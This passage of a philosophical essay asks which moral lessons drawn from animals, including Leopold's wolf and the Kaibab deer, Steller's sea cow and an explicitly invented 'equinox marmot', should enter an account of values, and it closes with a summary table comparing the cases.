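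These are separate lessons, though Leopold tells them as one. A dying wolf can show a man that she had a life of her own, which he hadn't considered when he fired, but she can't show him what deer will do to a hillside in twenty years. He learned that from hillsides where the wolves were missing, somewhat as the Cree hunters learned from the absence of the caribou.

The historical record also separates them. *Rediscovering and Rethinking Leopold's Green Fire* (Rolston, 2015) says that some people used to wonder whether Leopold had made the wolf up, since he wrote the essay only in April 1944, when an editor wanted something with more punch. The historian Flader (2012) had relied on Leopold's own account and had no evidence from the time. In 2009 her research turned up a letter he wrote to his mother in September 1909, when he was 22 and a few weeks into his first job. He mentions that he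 and a man called Wheatley have killed two timber wolves, and complains about the lack of deer and the loss of his pipe. Rolston finds no epiphany in the letter, and in 1920 Leopold was still telling sportsmen that somebody had to catch the last wolf or mountain lion in New Mexico.

*The Brutality of Aldo Leopold*, on an animal advocacy site, argues that by leaving the date out of the essay, Leopold gave the impression that he had believed for decades what he began to describe only at the end of his career. The Nature Institute's *Meeting Nature as a Presence* gives a kinder reading, on which he did glimpse the wolf as a being in its own right but took many years to act on it. The letter fits both readings, because Leopold may have felt this at the time and not told his mother, or he may have come to feel it later and misremembered when it began. On either reading the encounter wasn't enough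 by itself to change what he did, since he went on campaigning against wolves for at least eleven years.

The best-known evidence for the other lesson comes from the Kaibab Plateau, north of the Grand Canyon, where the US government killed predators to protect deer. By the usual figures, given in Nautilus' *What the Deer Are Telling Us*, the herd peaked at 100,000 in 1924, and 60% of the deer starved over the next two years. This became the standard textbook example of what happens without predators. Binkley, Moore and colleagues (2006) explain in *Was Aldo Leopold right about the Kaibab Deer herd?* that the story disappeared from textbooks late in the century, after critics pointed out that the deer counts were uncertain and that there were other explanations. One came from the ecologist Graeme Caughley, who, according to an EBSCO reference article, thought a change in food or habitat had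 probably set off the increase. Ranchers had reduced their grazing on the plateau in the same period, which would have left more food for the deer.

Binkley and colleagues looked for evidence that didn't depend on deer counts. Deer on the plateau eat mostly aspen in summer, so a huge herd should have left few young aspens to grow up. The researchers dated the living aspens and found about a tenth as many from the 1920s as they would otherwise have expected. Few dated from 1953 to 1962 either, after the herd had surged again. This is good evidence that there were far too many deer in the 1920s, but weaker evidence about why. The researchers accept that some uncertainty remains.

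It is weaker still as evidence about wolves. Nathaniel Brodie, writing in High Desert Journal, reports that between 1906 and 1923 government hunters on the plateau killed 781 mountain lions, 4,849 coyotes, 554 bobcats and 30 wolves, which was every wolf there. If predators had been limiting the deer, mountain lions were probably responsible for most of the effect. Yet people have merged the two lessons so completely that they now place Leopold's wolf on the Kaibab. Hunter-Ed, a site for people learning to hunt, describes his essay as an account of hunting a wolf there, but he shot her in the Apache National Forest, on the other side of Arizona, and the essay never mentions the Kaibab.

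Ecologists still disagree about how wolves affect plants. In 2025 one group claimed that the return of large predators to Yellowstone had allowed willows there to increase in volume by about 1,500%. *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade* (2025) replied that the calculation was partly circular and compared plots that didn't match.

If the sceptics are right that wolves make little difference to deer or willows, anyone who wanted wolves only to protect the range would lose that reason. Rolston points out that the lesson about deer only revised Leopold's account of game management. Wolves that keep deer healthy are useful to hunters, so he had learned a better way to get something he already wanted. What he saw in the wolf's eyes would still hold, because her life mattered to her whatever she did for the willows. If Leopold felt nothing in 1909 and added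 the green fire later, while writing, the lesson about deer would still stand, because it never depended on what he saw in her eyes.

The lessons also depend on wolves in different ways. If Leopold had missed her, he would still have watched the bare hillsides, and would probably have written about them without the green fire. If wolves had never lived in America, nobody could have compared a mountain before and after their removal, though people might have learned the same thing from mountain lions.

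A rule that admits only lessons from actual contact admits both lessons. If people have to justify a lesson without its source, they can keep only a caution from the deer, that one shouldn't remove a predator without knowing what else keeps its prey in check. This is good advice even if the Kaibab turns out to be a bad example of it. They can also justify the value of the wolf's own life, for reasons that apply to any animal that can suffer or enjoy itself. Leopold also writes of something "known only to her and to the mountain", which nobody can justify to a person who wasn't there. The rule about endorsement might admit it, because most people would accept that watching a death can teach you something, even if they wouldn't shoot a wolf to learn it. But under that rule people have to judge how Leopold acquired the value, and his readers disagree about that. Someone who trusts the essay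 could reasonably admit more than someone who trusts the letter.

The account should have one entry for the wolf's life and another for caution about predators, but none for the mountain. Rolston remarks that mountains know nothing and don't care, and the view Leopold gives to the mountain is his own.

### Steller's sea cow

The German naturalist Georg Wilhelm Steller sailed with Vitus Bering and spent the winter of 1741 on the island where their ship was wrecked. Herds of sea cows, relatives of the manatee that grew up to 30 feet long, grazed on seaweed along its shores. Steller was the only scientist who ever saw one alive. According to the University of Nebraska's introduction to *De Bestiis Marinis*, his 1751 book on sea animals, Europeans first met the sea cow in 1741 and it was extinct by 1768.

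People often retell two of Steller's observations, both from his journal, which Golder published in English in *Bering's Voyages* (1925). Steller writes that when the crew hooked a sea cow, all the others tried to save it. Some formed a circle around it to keep it from the beach, and some tried to overturn the boat. Others lay across the rope or tried to pull out the harpoon, which they managed several times. He also noticed that a male came back two days in a row to a female lying dead on the beach, "as if he would inform himself about her condition". Golder compared the printed journal with a manuscript copy he had found in 1917, and his notes record no difference in this passage.

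The Natural History Museum's *Steller's sea cow* describes a male trying to ram the boat that had caught a female, then following the boat to shore. The journal doesn't say what sex the animals that attacked the boat were, or that the male followed it. These details may come from Steller's longer description in *De Bestiis Marinis*, but they make the story more like a human romance than the journal's version is.

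Steller called what he saw "an uncommon love for one another", but there are other explanations. He says sea cows mated in June, after a long courtship in which the male pursued the female, and the crew began harpooning them late that month. The male may have come back to the beach to mate. Animals that crowd around a struggling companion might also lie across a rope by accident. It's harder to see how they would pull out a harpoon by accident several times, so the rescues are better evidence than the male's return. But nobody can repeat the observation, and the museum points out that nearly everything we know about the animals' behaviour comes from Steller's brief observations, often made while the men were slaughtering them.

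He may also have been quick to see devotion. He writes that when hunters took their young, sea otters would cry like small children and waste away to skeletons within two weeks. This may well be true, but it doesn't independently confirm what he says about the sea cows, because both reports depend on his judgment.

Steller doesn't seem to have drawn a moral lesson. The men carried the meat home rejoicing, and he thought the sea otter deserved great reverence because it had fed the crew and helped to treat their scurvy. His readers, who were not hungry, might conclude that one should stand by a companion even at the risk of one's own life. This lesson goes a little further than the dog owner's, because his dog risked nothing by waiting at the door. Readers might also learn from the extinction that people can eat a species to extinction within a generation.

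Someone else could read the same passage and learn nothing about courage. Steller adds that the herd always stayed where it was, however many the men killed, and that he saw no signs of remarkable intelligence. The sea cows may have stayed out of loyalty, or because they never understood the danger. As with Bobby, they didn't have to be moral agents to teach anyone. But an animal that doesn't know it is risking its life is a poor example of doing so willingly.

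Suppose no observer had arrived in time. This could have happened in two ways, and the difference matters to an account that relies on full information. In one, fur hunters found the island first and killed every sea cow without writing anything down. The rescues still took place, so a fully informed advisor would know about them, though ordinary people would have only bones as evidence. In the other, a disease killed the last sea cow in 1740, before anyone had thrown a harpoon at one off that island. No rescues took place, so the advisor could know only what sea cows would have done if somebody had attacked them. This case is much more like that of an animal nobody has met.

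If only lessons from actual contact count, what readers learned from the sea cow is excluded in both of these histories, unless they learned it elsewhere. They almost certainly would have, since people have always rescued each other from danger. If a lesson counts when we can justify it without the animal, this one counts whether or not Steller's ship ever reached the island, because we can explain why a companion in danger needs help without mentioning sea cows. The same is true of the lesson against eating a species out of existence, which people could also have learned from the passenger pigeon, a North American bird that commercial hunters wiped out largely for its meat.

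The sea cow's role as an object of concern doesn't depend on a witness, because any suffering the hunters caused was just as bad whether or not anyone recorded it. Reasonable judges could disagree about how far to trust one shipwrecked man, and about whether a fully informed person has to know what an extinct animal *would* have done. A judge shouldn't list loyalty again under sea cows, though she might extend the existing entry to cover danger.

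### The equinox marmot, an invented species

No such animal as the equinox marmot exists. Every line of the following description is invented, including the research:

- It is a rodent the size of a badger that lives in burrows on cold mountainsides.
- At each equinox it sleeps for nine days. The half of its brain that has been running its body shuts down, and the other half wakes up and takes over until the next equinox.
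- The halves share skills such as digging but have no memories of events in common. A summer animal may eat from a woman's hand, and in autumn the winter animal in the same body will run away from her.
- Both halves can feel pain, hunger and comfort.
- In the last weeks before the sleep, about four animals in five repair the burrow and store food that only the other half will eat. They can smell that the other half has been there. When researchers scrub the scent away, they store nothing.
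- The remaining one in five never stores anything, and its other half wakes up hungry.
- The people who meet it are alive today. They move to the mountain as adults and live beside the marmots for ten years. They have known dogs, and some of them have a parent with dementia.

Parts of this exist in nature. Squirrels store food to eat in winter, some wasps stock a nest for young they will never meet, and dolphins sleep with half their brain at a time. But no known animal looks after its body and home for another mind that is about to take them over.

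Ines, one of the people on the mountain, has a mother with dementia and expects to develop it too. After some years beside the marmots, she might come to think she should look after the woman she may become, who will remember nothing about her, as carefully as she would look after somebody else. We can call this *care for a successor*. She might instead decide that she has no right to bind that woman with instructions about her medical treatment. Or she might find the marmots charming and learn nothing. Care for a successor seems the most likely of these to be a lasting lesson, but this is only a guess.

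If we change one line of the description at a time and keep Ines's values the same, any difference in the answer comes from the description. If the halves shared their memories, the marmot would be saving food for its own winter, and Ines would at most learn to plan ahead. If four in five left the burrow filthy and the store empty, she might conclude that whoever comes after her can look after herself. If they stored food even without the scent, she would have less reason to think the food was meant for anyone.

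We can also keep the marmot and change the person. Somebody with no fear of dementia might think of the marmots mainly as odd neighbours, and somebody who has already arranged her affairs for old age might have nothing to learn from them. Regardless of the marmots or what anyone learns from them, the later woman will be able to feel pain and comfort, and Ines is in a good position to help her.

The description also assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is whether a woman with severe dementia is still the person who signed the instructions years before. People disagree about this, and the marmot isn't evidence that she is someone else, because its halves are two individuals only by stipulation. The halves also take turns, so each benefits from the other's work and their storing might be a fair exchange, whereas Ines's successor will never do anything for Ines. Someone who applied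 the lesson from the marmots directly to old age would overlook both points.

If we admit whatever some possible animal would teach, care for a successor enters the account, but so does its opposite, which the version with the empty store would teach. If we admit only lessons from actual contact, care for a successor stays out. If we require a justification that doesn't depend on the marmot, it enters because of what the later woman will feel. The idea that Ines has no right to leave instructions fails this last test, since its only support was the marmot's two minds. There might be a good argument for that idea, but it would have to be about people.

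Most people would probably accept ten years on the mountain as a harmless way to think about old age, but it shouldn't persuade them about the instructions, because the inventor chose what Ines would see there. A reasonable judge could accept care for a successor and still wonder whether it is ordinary prudence, because the later woman is Ines, or a duty to another person, because she is somebody else. The account may already contain one of these values, so it's worth checking before adding a new entry. The marmot itself shouldn't make anyone more confident.

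The table shows the results of the four cases under two of the rules, with a separate row for each of Leopold's two lessons.

| Case | Lesson | Admit only actual contact | Admit what people can justify without the animal | How to count it | Where judges could differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback song | People shouldn't turn whales into products, however many there are | In, if a recording is contact | In | Once; copies of the record add nothing | Whether the song's beauty is itself a reason |
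| Leopold's wolf | A wolf's life matters to her | In | In, except for what Leopold couldn't put into words | One entry for the wolf | Whether he learned it in 1909 or decades later |
| Deer without predators | Don't remove a predator without knowing what else checks its prey | In | In, as advice to be cautious | A separate entry from the wolf | How much predators, and wolves in particular, control deer |
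| Sea cow | Stand by a companion even in danger | In through Steller; out if nobody had seen it, unless people learned it elsewhere | In either way | An extension of loyalty | How far to trust one observer |
| Equinox marmot (invented) | Care for the person you may become, even if she won't remember you | Out | In | Once at most, with no added confidence | Whether it is prudence or a duty to someone else |
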